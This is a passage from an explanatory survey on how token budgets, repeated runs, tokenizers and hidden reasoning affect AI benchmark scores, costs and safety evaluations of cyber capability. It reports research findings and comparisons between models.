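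The efficiency figures could also be too low, since newer models solve harder tasks, which tend to take more tokens. On the tasks that every model could solve, the saving was 60% for capture-the-flag, 39% for Terminal-Bench, 37% for HealthBench and 22% for SWE-Bench Pro. There was still no clear change on Humanity's Last Exam, and FrontierMath had too few shared tasks to measure a change.

These are averages over many tasks. According to AISI, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

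### Why a small budget can hide progress

A token limit excludes successes that would come after it, so a low limit lowers a model's score more as the model gets better at long tasks. Suppose an older model solves 40 of 100 tasks, all within a million tokens. A newer model solves 45 within a million tokens and another 25 using between one and ten million. The newer model leads by 5 points with a limit of one million tokens and by 30 points with a limit of ten million.

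In AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens used in any successful run increased with the time a skilled person would need for the task. No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI estimates that the tokens needed grow roughly in proportion to human time. But its examples rise faster, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to billions for a week's work, so the exact relationship is still uncertain.

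Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons a benchmark score can rise with the token budget. The model may do better on the same task when it uses more tokens, or the larger budget may be enough for it to finish larger tasks. In the second case, extra tokens don't help on tasks the model can already finish, but the average score across tasks of different lengths still rises smoothly. Someone who wants to know whether extra tokens will help on a particular task needs the curve of score against budget for tasks of that size.

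Newer models also often need fewer tokens per task and start to succeed at lower budgets, which should have the opposite effect, helping them most when tokens are scarce. Which effect is stronger depends on the benchmark. On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens than older ones did, but the other three benchmarks showed little or no such trend. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* likewise finds that the largest useful budget grows over time but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend.

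The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be progressing. AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, this length doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. For models released over the past year, AISI found the trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. For the best models, the larger budget raised the estimated length from about two hours to 14.

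The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the numbers. The longest task in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more, so a figure of 14 hours is an extrapolation. The same report notes that without the low limit, the newest models succeeded too often for their task length to be calculated. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt even with 2.5 million tokens. Once a model solves every task, measuring further progress requires harder tasks rather than a larger budget.

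### One long run or ten short ones

A budget of ten million tokens allows either one long run or ten runs of a million tokens each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by cutting their recorded runs at different lengths, and scored the ten runs by pass@10.

| Benchmark | Total budget | One run | Ten runs | Budget from which ten runs do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
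| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

Splitting the budget helps only when each run is long enough to finish. If a model solves a problem half the time, but never with fewer than three million tokens, one run of ten million tokens succeeds half the time and ten runs of one million always fail. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten runs outperform one run with the same total budget once each has about 22,000 tokens, while on SWE-Bench Pro each needs two or three million. If the budget allows less than that per run, a single long run works better.

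However, equal budgets in this comparison do not guarantee equal token use. Without feedback, 98% of the runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended early because the model repeated itself, leaving the rest of their tokens unused. Ten runs probably use much more of the budget because each one starts fresh. Part of the 19-point advantage may therefore come from using more tokens, and a single run that restarted whenever it got stuck might close some of the gap.

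The HealthBench result is weaker still. A run counted as a success if its score exceeded 0.38, the median, and the grading model was unreliable. Compared with the consensus of two stronger models, it scored 17% of submissions too high by more than 0.2 and about as many too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out in the average, but they don't cancel when the best of ten runs counts, because one inflated grade is enough. If the errors were independent, there would be an 84% chance that at least one of ten submissions got such a grade. The errors tend to cluster on the same questions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, so grading errors explain very little of the gain there.

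On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from ten runs, but with only six models the trends are only suggestive. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one, as did Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. The researchers attribute the pattern to newer models making better use of a long run. A simpler explanation is that models that already solve most tasks in one run have less left to gain. That can't explain why some models did worse with ten runs, but on FrontierMath that result may depend on a single problem.

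### Who recognises the right answer?

Even single-run scores, like pass@k, depend on the assumption that somebody notices when an answer is right, because a run that submits nine wrong answers and one right one counts as solved. This is realistic when a program can check the result, as with a formal proof, software with good tests, or a cyber task in which the attacker either gets the data or doesn't. It is not realistic for a patient who gets ten different medical answers and has no such check.

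McFadyen and colleagues also scored the no-feedback runs using only the first or last submission, which is closer to ordinary use. Scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where the models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because the models kept their correct solutions. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best of several answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

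The researchers call their results a conservative lower bound on what simple methods can achieve, since more elaborate harnesses might do better. That holds for users who can check answers, but the scores can be too high for users who must accept the model's last answer without checking it.

### Budgets in safety testing

Governments and developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, to decide which precautions a release needs. A test with too small a token budget can underestimate these abilities, because a model that fails at two million tokens may succeed for someone who can pay for fifty million. An underestimate can do more harm than an overestimate, since it may lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs.

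In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, which many people could afford. An attacker with one target might need only a few runs, but an evaluator needs several attempts at each of many tasks. At about $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 per model.

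Success rose by roughly the same amount with every doubling of the budget, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many extra tokens as the last. Irregular proposes using the cost per success to choose a stopping point. This measure includes failed attempts, as Zhou and colleagues' tokens per correct answer does. It is high at small budgets, because few runs succeed, and falls as the budget grows. Eventually it rises again, because the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong.

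To illustrate the risk, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. But 50 million tokens are also enough for 25 attempts at the lower budget. If every task had a 5% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of the 25 would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the single long run. If the model instead always solved the same 5% of tasks, the extra attempts would not solve any more. A safety test therefore has to report success on each task and include repeated short attempts as well as long ones.

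Results at low budgets still matter to evaluators because they show what an attacker with little money could do. An ability that appears at 2 million tokens is available to far more people than one that takes 100 million. As prices fall, results that are expensive today become cheap. Two models with the same score at 100 million tokens may therefore pose different risks now if one of them reaches most of that score at 2 million.

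Measuring a trend across models requires matching token budgets. Epoch AI raised its limit for FrontierMath from 100,000 tokens to a million during 2025, so the trend in its published scores reflects both better models and a larger budget. NIST, the US standards agency, published a better-matched comparison, in which two Chinese models had the same limit of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

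A single shared token limit is not enough, however, because a low limit can hide how much better the newer models perform. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range and publishing the full curve of performance against budget, along with the rules on submissions, feedback and parallel runs. Such details are often missing. Of 61 sources they reviewed, including developers' announcements and leaderboards, 42 gave no token budget.

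AISI kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens for its long-running trend so that results stay measurable and comparable over time, though it acknowledges that this understates what models can do. It uses much higher limits for its hardest tests. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and was still making progress at the limit of 100 million tokens. In the data of McFadyen and colleagues, a newer version of the model levelled off close to the maximum score before reaching that limit.

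AISI has since built harder tests. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

Choosing a high enough budget is also getting harder. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some models now keep improving with far more compute per task than they ever used in training, which makes dangerous abilities much harder to test for. If that is right, evaluators can no longer use a developer's training limits to predict where a model's performance will level off, and have to keep raising the budget to find out.

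According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, some evaluations already need hundreds of millions of tokens. In trials on public benchmarks, AISI's tool for ending an evaluation once the estimates are precise enough eliminated 57% to 97% of the planned runs. The tool reduces the number of runs but not the length of each one. To shorten the runs, AISI is trying to forecast high-budget scores from lower-budget runs, which is difficult when models have no success on the hardest tasks until late in the budget.

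## How much token use differs between models and between runs

The experiments described so far changed one thing at a time, such as the tools or the token budget. Most published figures on token use come from a simpler design. Researchers give several models the same questions, run each model at a setting its developer offers, and count the tokens it writes. Buyers can learn from these figures what to expect from a product, but the researchers hold only the questions fixed.

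### The first measurements

In March 2025, Balachandran and colleagues at Microsoft Research compared nine models on eight kinds of task. Besides the fivefold gap between DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME, they found that no model was the most token-efficient on every task. The reasoning models generally wrote more on harder problems, but this didn't always help. On a calendar-planning test, token use rose steadily with difficulty and accuracy held up fairly well. On the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points, token use stopped rising at the sixth of eight difficulty levels, and accuracy fell much faster than on the calendar test.

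Later that year, Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The open models generally wrote 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens, and up to ten times as many on trivial questions such as the capital of Australia. The study used only five knowledge questions, six mathematics problems and a handful of logic puzzles. It also left out mathematics problems that might take more than 30,000 tokens, which may have narrowed the measured gaps.

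In one of their examples, an AIME problem about apples on six trees, a version of DeepSeek R1 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. The OpenAI model wrote in clipped phrases and checked its result far less often. It is an open-weight model, so short reasoning doesn't depend on keeping the weights secret. The gap probably reflects what the developers trained their models to do.

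Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies. Many newer models have effort settings, so one model can now cover much of the range of token use that used to separate different models. But large gaps between models remain. In *GardenBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 averaged fewer than 1,000 output tokens, while the older open model Kimi K2 averaged more than 3,000 at similar accuracy. Cohere's Command A+ averaged over 10,000 and scored only 47%.

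### OckBench and its 26-fold gap

The 2026 version of *OckBench* reports the widest gaps. Du and colleagues tested 37 combinations of model and effort setting on 200 problems (100 in mathematics, 60 in programming and 40 in science). The table gives some of the results. The costs cover the output tokens for all 200 problems.

| Model and setting | Accuracy | Output tokens per problem | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
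| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 90.0% | 13,271 | $79.60 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 86.0% | 4,692 | $28.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.5% | 28,582 | $142.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 7,481 | $37.40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, maximum effort | 82.5% | 83,585 | $4.70 |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 82.0% | 3,177 | $9.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 3,263 | $7.80 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75.0% | 42,243 | $29.60 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved one more problem than GPT-5.4 but wrote 26 times as many tokens. Differences in how the models divide text into tokens can't explain this gap, since they came to at most 10% in the researchers' check. Effort settings may explain part of it, because DeepSeek ran at maximum effort and GPT-5.4 at medium, and GPT-5.5 used 2.8 times as many tokens at extra-high effort as at medium. DeepSeek's run still cost half as much as GPT-5.4's because its price per token was about one-fiftieth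 as high, so a buyer who doesn't mind waiting might well prefer it.

The two Claude models are easier to compare, since they come from the same developer and had the same price per token. Opus 4.7 used about a quarter as many tokens as Opus 4.6 in each of the three subjects and solved three fewer problems overall. It did better than Opus 4.6 in science, solving 34 of the 40 problems rather than 28, but worse in mathematics, solving 81 of the 100 problems rather than 88. With so few problems, either difference could be due to chance.

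Du and colleagues chose their problems in a way that makes the gaps look larger than they would on a random sample. They started with problems from existing tests and removed those that nearly all or almost none of a trial group of models could solve. From the rest, they kept the problems on which the models' token counts varied most. Suppose one model writes 2,000 tokens on every problem, and another writes 4,000 on nine problems out of ten and 60,000 on the tenth. Over all ten problems, the second model writes 4.8 times as many tokens as the first, but on a benchmark made up only of problems like the tenth, it writes 30 times as many.

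This selection suits *OckBench*'s purpose of distinguishing concise models from verbose ones with a small set of problems, but it makes the 26-fold figure a poor guide to ordinary use. The six models that Zeng and colleagues ran on standard mathematics tests without a limit scored within five points of each other and differed less than fourfold in average tokens. These were not the models behind the 26-fold figure, so the selection explains only part of the gap between the two figures.

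*OckBench* also includes Qwen3.5 models of different sizes. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 21.5% with 116,200 tokens per problem, and the 397-billion-parameter model scored 67.5% with 26,200. The small model used about 540,000 tokens per correct answer, and the large one about 39,000. The small model even needs more arithmetic per problem, because the large one uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Du and colleagues call this the "Overthinking Tax" on small models.

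It is less clear that small models are wordier in general. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a study in which Kaiser and colleagues tested 25 models on artificial reasoning problems. The share of tokens beyond what the answer required varied about ninefold between models but was only weakly related to model size. The small Qwen model may have written so much partly because it failed so often, and failed attempts tend to be long.

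### When the cheaper model costs more

Buyers can look up a model's price per token, but not how many tokens it will write. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of every pair of eight models on each of 12 tasks. The model with the lower list price cost more in 32% of the 336 comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had a list price 80% below that of GPT-5.4 but cost 38% more across all the tasks.

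A reversal happens when the cheaper model's extra tokens outweigh its lower price. The first version of the study, which covered nine tasks, included GPT-5.2 at $14 per million output tokens and Gemini 3 Flash at $3. At those prices, Gemini costs more than GPT-5.2 if it writes more than about 4.7 times as many tokens. On an AIME problem about a lottery, both models gave the right answer with a similar explanation, but GPT-5.2 wrote 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini wrote 11,749. Including the final answers, Gemini wrote 12 times as many tokens and cost about 2.5 times as much.

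To find out which part of the bill caused the reversals, Chen and colleagues recalculated the costs as if reasoning tokens were free. The average number of reversals per task, out of 28 pairs of models, fell from 6.1 to 1.8. This is good evidence that reasoning tokens cause most of the reversals, but it doesn't explain why some models reason at such length.

In agent tasks, cost also depends on the number of turns, and the two factors multiply. The later version of the study therefore uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its causes. The method changes the factors from one model's values to the other's, one at a time and in every possible order, and averages each factor's effect.

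Suppose model A takes 10 turns with 1,000 reasoning tokens each, model B takes 20 turns with 3,000 each, and both charge $10 per million tokens. A costs 10 cents and B costs 60 cents, a difference of 50 cents. If we start from A and increase the number of turns first, the extra turns add 10 cents and the longer reasoning then adds 40. If we lengthen the reasoning first, it adds 20 cents and the extra turns then add 30. Averaged over the two orders, the extra turns account for 20 cents and the longer reasoning for 30.

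According to Moon, the reversals in single-turn tasks come mainly from the amount of reasoning, while in agent tasks the extra turns and growing context also contribute. Chen and colleagues report that one model may take ten times as many turns as another on the same query.

The share of reversals depends heavily on which models and settings the researchers included. The first version of the study reports 55 reversals in 252 comparisons. Its cost tables show that 25 of them involve Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model that Chen and colleagues ran with reasoning switched off. Another 16 come from two pairs of models with similar list prices, which the researchers define as the input price plus the output price. The pairs are GPT-5.2 ($15.75) with Gemini 3.1 Pro ($14.00), and Kimi K2.5 ($3.60) with Gemini 3 Flash ($3.50).

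That leaves 14 reversals in 171 comparisons between reasoning models whose prices clearly differ, or about 8%. The largest reversal in the study, where Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku despite a lower list price, was also between a model that reasons and one that doesn't. Among models that reason, the largest was about ninefold, between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on a test of factual questions. These reversals affect what users actually pay, but as Moon points out, the study analyses cost separately from answer quality, so the model that turned out cheaper may also have solved fewer problems.

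### The same question, run again

Token use also varies when one model answers the same question several times, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. Chen and colleagues ran three models six times on each of 60 AIME problems. GPT-5 Mini's longest run on a problem used up to 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens as its shortest. The largest ratio was 2.9 for GPT-5.2 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash.

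Typical variation was much smaller than these extremes. The standard deviation between runs of the same problem averaged 38% of the mean for GPT-5 Mini, 24% for GPT-5.2 and 13% for Gemini. Balachandran and colleagues had already found such variation in 2025, even on questions that a model answered correctly every time, so failed runs don't fully explain it.

This variation makes the cost of a single answer hard to predict, but it affects a benchmark average less. If 60 problems took similar numbers of tokens, independent variation of 38% on each would change the average by only about 5%. In practice, a few long runs can account for much of the total. In Moon's run of Claude Fable 5 on AIME 2026, the median call cost 10 cents and the most expensive cost $1.99, nearly a third of the total. Without that call, the average would have been 15 cents instead of 22.

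Token use can vary even more for agents, because an early decision affects what they read for the rest of the run. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older test of repairing real software. On average, a model's highest-token run on a task used about twice as many total tokens as its lowest, and in the most extreme case 30 times as many. In the high-token runs, the agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files.

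The models were also poor at predicting their own token use. The estimates they gave before starting had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and every model tended to underestimate.

The differences between models were more consistent. On average, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. To check whether unsolved tasks explained the gap, Bai and colleagues looked separately at 230 tasks that every model solved and 100 that none did. The models ranked in a similar order by token use in both groups. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the unsolved tasks than on the solved ones, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more.

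### Why wrong answers are longer

Several studies have found that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. Prucs and colleagues tested 19 open models on five benchmarks and report that 97% of the models used more compute on wrong answers. That figure probably refers to pairs of model and benchmark, since 18 of 19 models would be 95%. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found the same pattern on three sets of mathematics problems.

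Wrong answers can be longer on average than right ones even if long reasoning doesn't cause mistakes, because harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more wrong answers. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens on each of 100 easy questions and gets 90 right, and writes 10,000 on each of 100 hard questions and gets 40 right. Its right answers average about 4,500 tokens and its wrong ones about 8,900, even though length has no effect on whether it gets a given question right.

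Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025), in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, tried to control for problem difficulty. They gave 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems to OpenAI's o1-mini and to o3-mini at medium and high effort, and adjusted for each problem's field and for four levels of difficulty. Each additional 1,000 reasoning tokens was still associated with a drop in accuracy of 3.16 percentage points for o1-mini, 1.96 for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.81 for o3-mini at high effort.

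They suggest that models may reason longer on problems they can't solve, or that each additional step may be another chance for error. Adjusting for four levels of difficulty can't rule out the first explanation, because problems at the same level still differ in difficulty, and a problem that is easy for people may be hard for a model. In Bai and colleagues' software tasks, 6.7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour.

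Comparing the two effort settings of o3-mini is more informative, because they change how long the model reasons about the same problems. According to Ballon and colleagues, high effort at least doubled the reasoning tokens, and accuracy rose by about four points. If length by itself caused the drop they measured across problems, 1.96 points per 1,000 tokens, accuracy should have fallen. Some individual runs may still go wrong because they are long, but that drop can't be the effect of letting the model reason longer.

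Comparing repeated runs of the same task also removes differences in difficulty. When Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a task by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The extra tokens in the more expensive runs therefore did little to improve accuracy, but there is no sign that they reduced it much. Even in this comparison, mistakes could be causing the higher token use, since an agent that makes a mistake early may spend many turns looking for it.

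Because failed runs tend to be longer, a model that fails more often will usually have a higher average token count, even if it uses no more tokens than another model on the problems both can solve. Comparing token counts only on problems that both models solved avoids this, but it leaves out the hardest problems, where the differences in token use may be largest.

### Whether answers are still getting longer

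In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models' output on benchmark questions was growing about fivefold a year, and Du and colleagues still cite that figure in 2026. At that rate, a typical answer length of 5,000 tokens would grow to 25,000 after one year and 125,000 after two. Longer output also accounts for some of the progress on benchmarks. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that roughly half of the best models' progress on GPQA Diamond came from spending more on inference.

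The evidence since then is mixed. Nous Research had already found in 2025 that closed models were becoming more concise from version to version, while DeepSeek's and Qwen's models were becoming wordier. In the *OckBench* results, Claude's output fell by almost three quarters between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but GPT-5.5 wrote about 48% more than GPT-5.4 with both at medium effort. A single growth rate also means less now that one model can have several effort levels, because a developer can change the average by changing the default effort level, even if the model stays the same.

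### What changes along with the model

All these measurements compare what Moon calls products, so the model, its settings and its price list change together. For example, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 at high effort, GPT-5 Mini at medium effort and Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, so a difference in token use could come from the training, the architecture or the setting.

Token figures for the same model name can vary widely. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1,615 tokens on the *OckBench* leaderboard, 4,844 on the mathematics tests of Zeng and colleagues, and about 17,600 reasoning tokens per query in the first version of the price study. The different questions probably explain only part of this variation. Du and colleagues also describe a test in which the model reached a limit of about 64,000 tokens on roughly a quarter of 200 problems. Those problems alone would bring the average across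 all 200 to about 16,000, ten times the leaderboard figure, so the two results presumably come from different settings or versions of the benchmark.

Bai and colleagues used the same harness for every model, which removes one of these differences, but a harness can suit some models better than others. Kimi K2 may have used more tokens than GPT-5 because of its training or because it worked less well with that harness, and the token counts would look the same either way.

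## Why equal token counts are not equal compute

The comparisons so far have mostly counted tokens, but a token from one model can take several times as much arithmetic as a token from another, and it can hold more or less text. For commercial models, the token count usually comes from the company that charges for using the model.

### Model size

By the 2 × N rule, a model with fewer active parameters can generate more tokens than another model and still use less compute. Three Qwen3.5 models that Du and colleagues tested on *OckBench* show this. Two of them are mixtures of experts, whose names give their total and active parameters, so 397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion for each token. The operations below are calculated with the same rule, and the costs cover the output for all 200 problems.

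| Model | Tokens per problem | Operations per problem | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 116,222 | 2,090 trillion | $3.50 | 21.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 43,364 | 260 trillion | $8.70 | 46.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 26,178 | 890 trillion | $12.30 | 67.5% |

The 35B model generated 66% more tokens than the 397B model but needed less than a third of the operations. It solved fewer problems but still used fewer operations per correct answer, about 570 trillion compared with 1,320 trillion for the larger model. The 397B model used the fewest tokens, the 35B model used the fewest operations, and the 9B model cost the least.

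A smaller model does less arithmetic than a larger one if its answers are longer by a factor smaller than the ratio of their active parameters. The 397B model has 5.7 times as many active parameters as the 35B model, which wrote 1.7 times as much, so the 35B model did less arithmetic. The 9B model did more arithmetic than the 397B model, because it wrote 4.4 times as much and the 397B model has only 1.9 times as many active parameters.

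The cost of running a model also depends on memory. A provider has to keep all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model in memory, including those a given token doesn't use. This may be one reason why the 35B model's tokens cost nearly seven times as much as the 9B model's, even though each 35B token takes only a third as much arithmetic.

Outsiders can't do this calculation for most closed models, because the developers don't publish parameter counts. In their chart of model sizes, Du and colleagues treated closed models in the same tier, such as Claude Opus and Gemini Pro, as equally large.

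### Counting operations component by component

Even within one model, later tokens take more compute because of attention. The 2 × N rule leaves attention out, but Prucs and colleagues include it. Their estimate adds up the operations in each layer's feed-forward block, which holds most of the parameters; in the projections that prepare the input for attention; in attention itself; and in the final step that computes a probability for every possible next token. Only the attention term grows with the length of the text.

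For Qwen3-4B, their formula gives about 7.3 billion operations per token for everything except attention. Over a response of G tokens, attention adds roughly 184,000 × G² operations if the prompt is short. One response of 40,000 tokens therefore takes about 590 trillion operations, half of them for attention. Ten responses of 4,000 tokens take about 320 trillion in total. An experiment that gives one long attempt the same total number of tokens as ten short ones can thus give the long attempt 1.8 times as much compute.

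Prucs and colleagues ran 19 open models on GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and the February 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. Each model answered every question once and could write until its context window was full. Mixture-of-experts models led the Pareto frontier of accuracy against operations, especially on the three harder tests. One of them, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, had the highest accuracy on every test except GSM8K, where it tied for first. That accuracy alone puts it on the frontier for the other four tests, however much compute it used.

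The researchers also found that extra compute stops helping at a point that depends on the test. They put this point below 10^16 operations per question for GSM8K and MATH-500. This bound is very loose because, by their formula, Qwen3-4B would have to write about 200,000 tokens to reach it. Their results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at three effort settings are more informative.

| Test | Low | Medium | High |
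|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.2% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| MATH-500 | 89.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 68.6% | 70.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 56.6% | 80.0% |

Going from medium to high effort did not improve this model's scores on the two easier tests. The model answered about four more questions correctly on GPQA and solved seven more of the 30 AIME problems. On AIME, it had not clearly reached the point where more effort stops helping.

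### Are small models efficient?

Prucs and colleagues report that models with 1 to 8 billion parameters can match much larger ones by reasoning longer, often with less compute overall. Du and colleagues stress instead that small models waste tokens. Both findings can be right, because the two studies compare different models on different problems.

In the first study, Qwen3-4B with reasoning scored 76.7% on AIME, while Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 26.7%. Qwen3-4B has about a seventh as many parameters, so it can write nearly seven times as many tokens before it uses more arithmetic than Gemma. But Gemma 3 is not a reasoning model, and the gap may come more from training than from size. Du and colleagues compared models from a single family, on problems they picked partly because token use varied widely. On the mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 200,282 tokens and solved nine out of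 100. Longer reasoning can make up for fewer parameters only on problems that the small model has some chance of solving.

Prucs and colleagues may have overestimated the compute used by Qwen3-30B-A3B, which would make the small models look better by comparison. With reasoning enabled for both, Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen3-4B on all five tests, and with 3 billion active parameters it should need slightly less arithmetic per token. But putting the values from the paper's appendix into its formula gives about 30 billion operations per token for the larger model, five times what the 2 × N rule gives and four times the figure for Qwen3-4B. The formula multiplies the width of one expert by the number of active experts, which is eight, but the listed width of 6,144 probably already covers all eight. If the published frontier rests on these values, correcting them would strengthen the finding about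 mixtures of experts and weaken the case for small dense models.

Du and colleagues' "Overthinking Tax" also depends on whether it is measured in tokens or money. Qwen3.5-9B used 14 times as many tokens per correct answer as the 397B model, but at the prices in their table, a correct answer cost about 8 cents from the small model and 9 cents from the large one.

### Different tokenizers

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. Developers choose their own, so the same paragraph might be 100 tokens for one model and 140 for another. Du and colleagues split the complete output of one model with several tokenizers and found differences of at most 10%. The paper doesn't name the tokenizers, and some in use in 2026 differ by far more.

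In *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT*, Playcode, which sells an AI website builder, counted the tokens in one file of code.

| Tokenizer | Tokens |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 series | 681 |
| Grok 4.5 | 718 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 788 |
| Claude, older | 898 |
| Claude, newest | 1,178 |

Playcode found that the newest Claude tokenizer produces about 1.4 times as many tokens as the GPT-5 series tokenizer for the same English prose. It tested only one file, but TensorZero's *Stop comparing price per million tokens* reports a similar difference. Claude Opus 4.7 has twice the list price of GPT-5.4 per input token, yet the same text costs 3.1 times as much to send, which implies nearly 1.6 times as many tokens. Tool descriptions cost 5.3 times as much, though that figure may also include text that the provider adds around each tool.

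Anthropic's change of tokenizer also affects comparisons between its own models. Prices reported by TensorZero imply that the same input takes 22% to 39% more tokens on Opus 4.7 than on Opus 4.6, depending on the type of content. On *OckBench*, Opus 4.7 wrote about a quarter as many tokens as Opus 4.6. If the new tokenizer also adds 30% to the token count of reasoning text, the amount of text fell almost fivefold.

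The tutorial *【Day 11】新世代 tokenizer* (Chill 77, 2026) lists Claude Fable 5 among the models with the new tokenizer. Fable 5.1, which used 2.9 times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra in the September comparison, presumably has it too. If so, it wrote only about twice as much text, at the ratio for English prose. OpenAI's recent models seem easier to compare with one another. Willison (2026), a software developer, cites an experiment in which the same test inputs came to 44,794 tokens on each of seven models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.

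Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* measures output speed in standard tokens, as counted by an OpenAI tokenizer, so a model doesn't look faster just because its own tokens are shorter. Prices, however, generally refer to each model's own tokens. Converting exactly between the two kinds of token requires the text, so for hidden reasoning an outsider can only apply a ratio measured on other text.

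Converting token counts to a standard token makes amounts of text comparable, but it distorts estimates of compute. If a tokenizer splits a sentence into 40% more tokens, the model runs 40% more forward passes to write it. Compute estimates therefore have to use the model's own token count.

### Work that the user cannot see

Anyone can run an open model and count the tokens it generates, but the reasoning of closed models is usually hidden, so researchers have to rely on the provider's figures. Du and colleagues took their counts for closed models from the companies' usage records and counting tools.

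A provider may also run several attempts and return only one. If it runs eight attempts of 5,000 tokens each and reports only the tokens in the one it returns, the reported count is an eighth of what the model generated. If it reports the tokens from all eight, the count is correct but is the same as for a single attempt of 40,000 tokens, which takes more compute and more time.

An outsider can partly check a reported token count by comparing the visible answer with its share of the count and using the waiting time to roughly estimate the rest. At 100 tokens per second, a 60-second wait before the answer begins corresponds to about 6,000 tokens. But the speed varies, some of the wait may be queueing, and attempts that run in parallel hardly add to it, so timing can reveal only large errors. The direction of an error is also hard to predict, because a company gains from a high count if it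 charges by the token and from a low one if it advertises efficiency.

Reported token counts can be hard to interpret. On *OckBench*, GPT-5.4 used more tokens at higher effort in programming and science, as expected, but in mathematics its reported average fell from 4,646 tokens at low effort to 3,235 at medium and 659 at high. High effort may somehow have produced very short solutions, or the count may omit part of the reasoning. Du and colleagues also exclude runs that ended in an error from the average, which would lower it if long runs failed more often. They have published the token counts, response times and stopping reasons of individual runs, which might show whether this happened, but OpenAI has not released the text of the reasoning.

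When Artificial Analysis has no figure for a model's average reasoning tokens, it assumes 2,000. A default like this can be far off for a particular model, since average output on *OckBench* ranged from 260 tokens for GPT-5.5 with no reasoning effort to more than 116,000 for Qwen3.5-9B.

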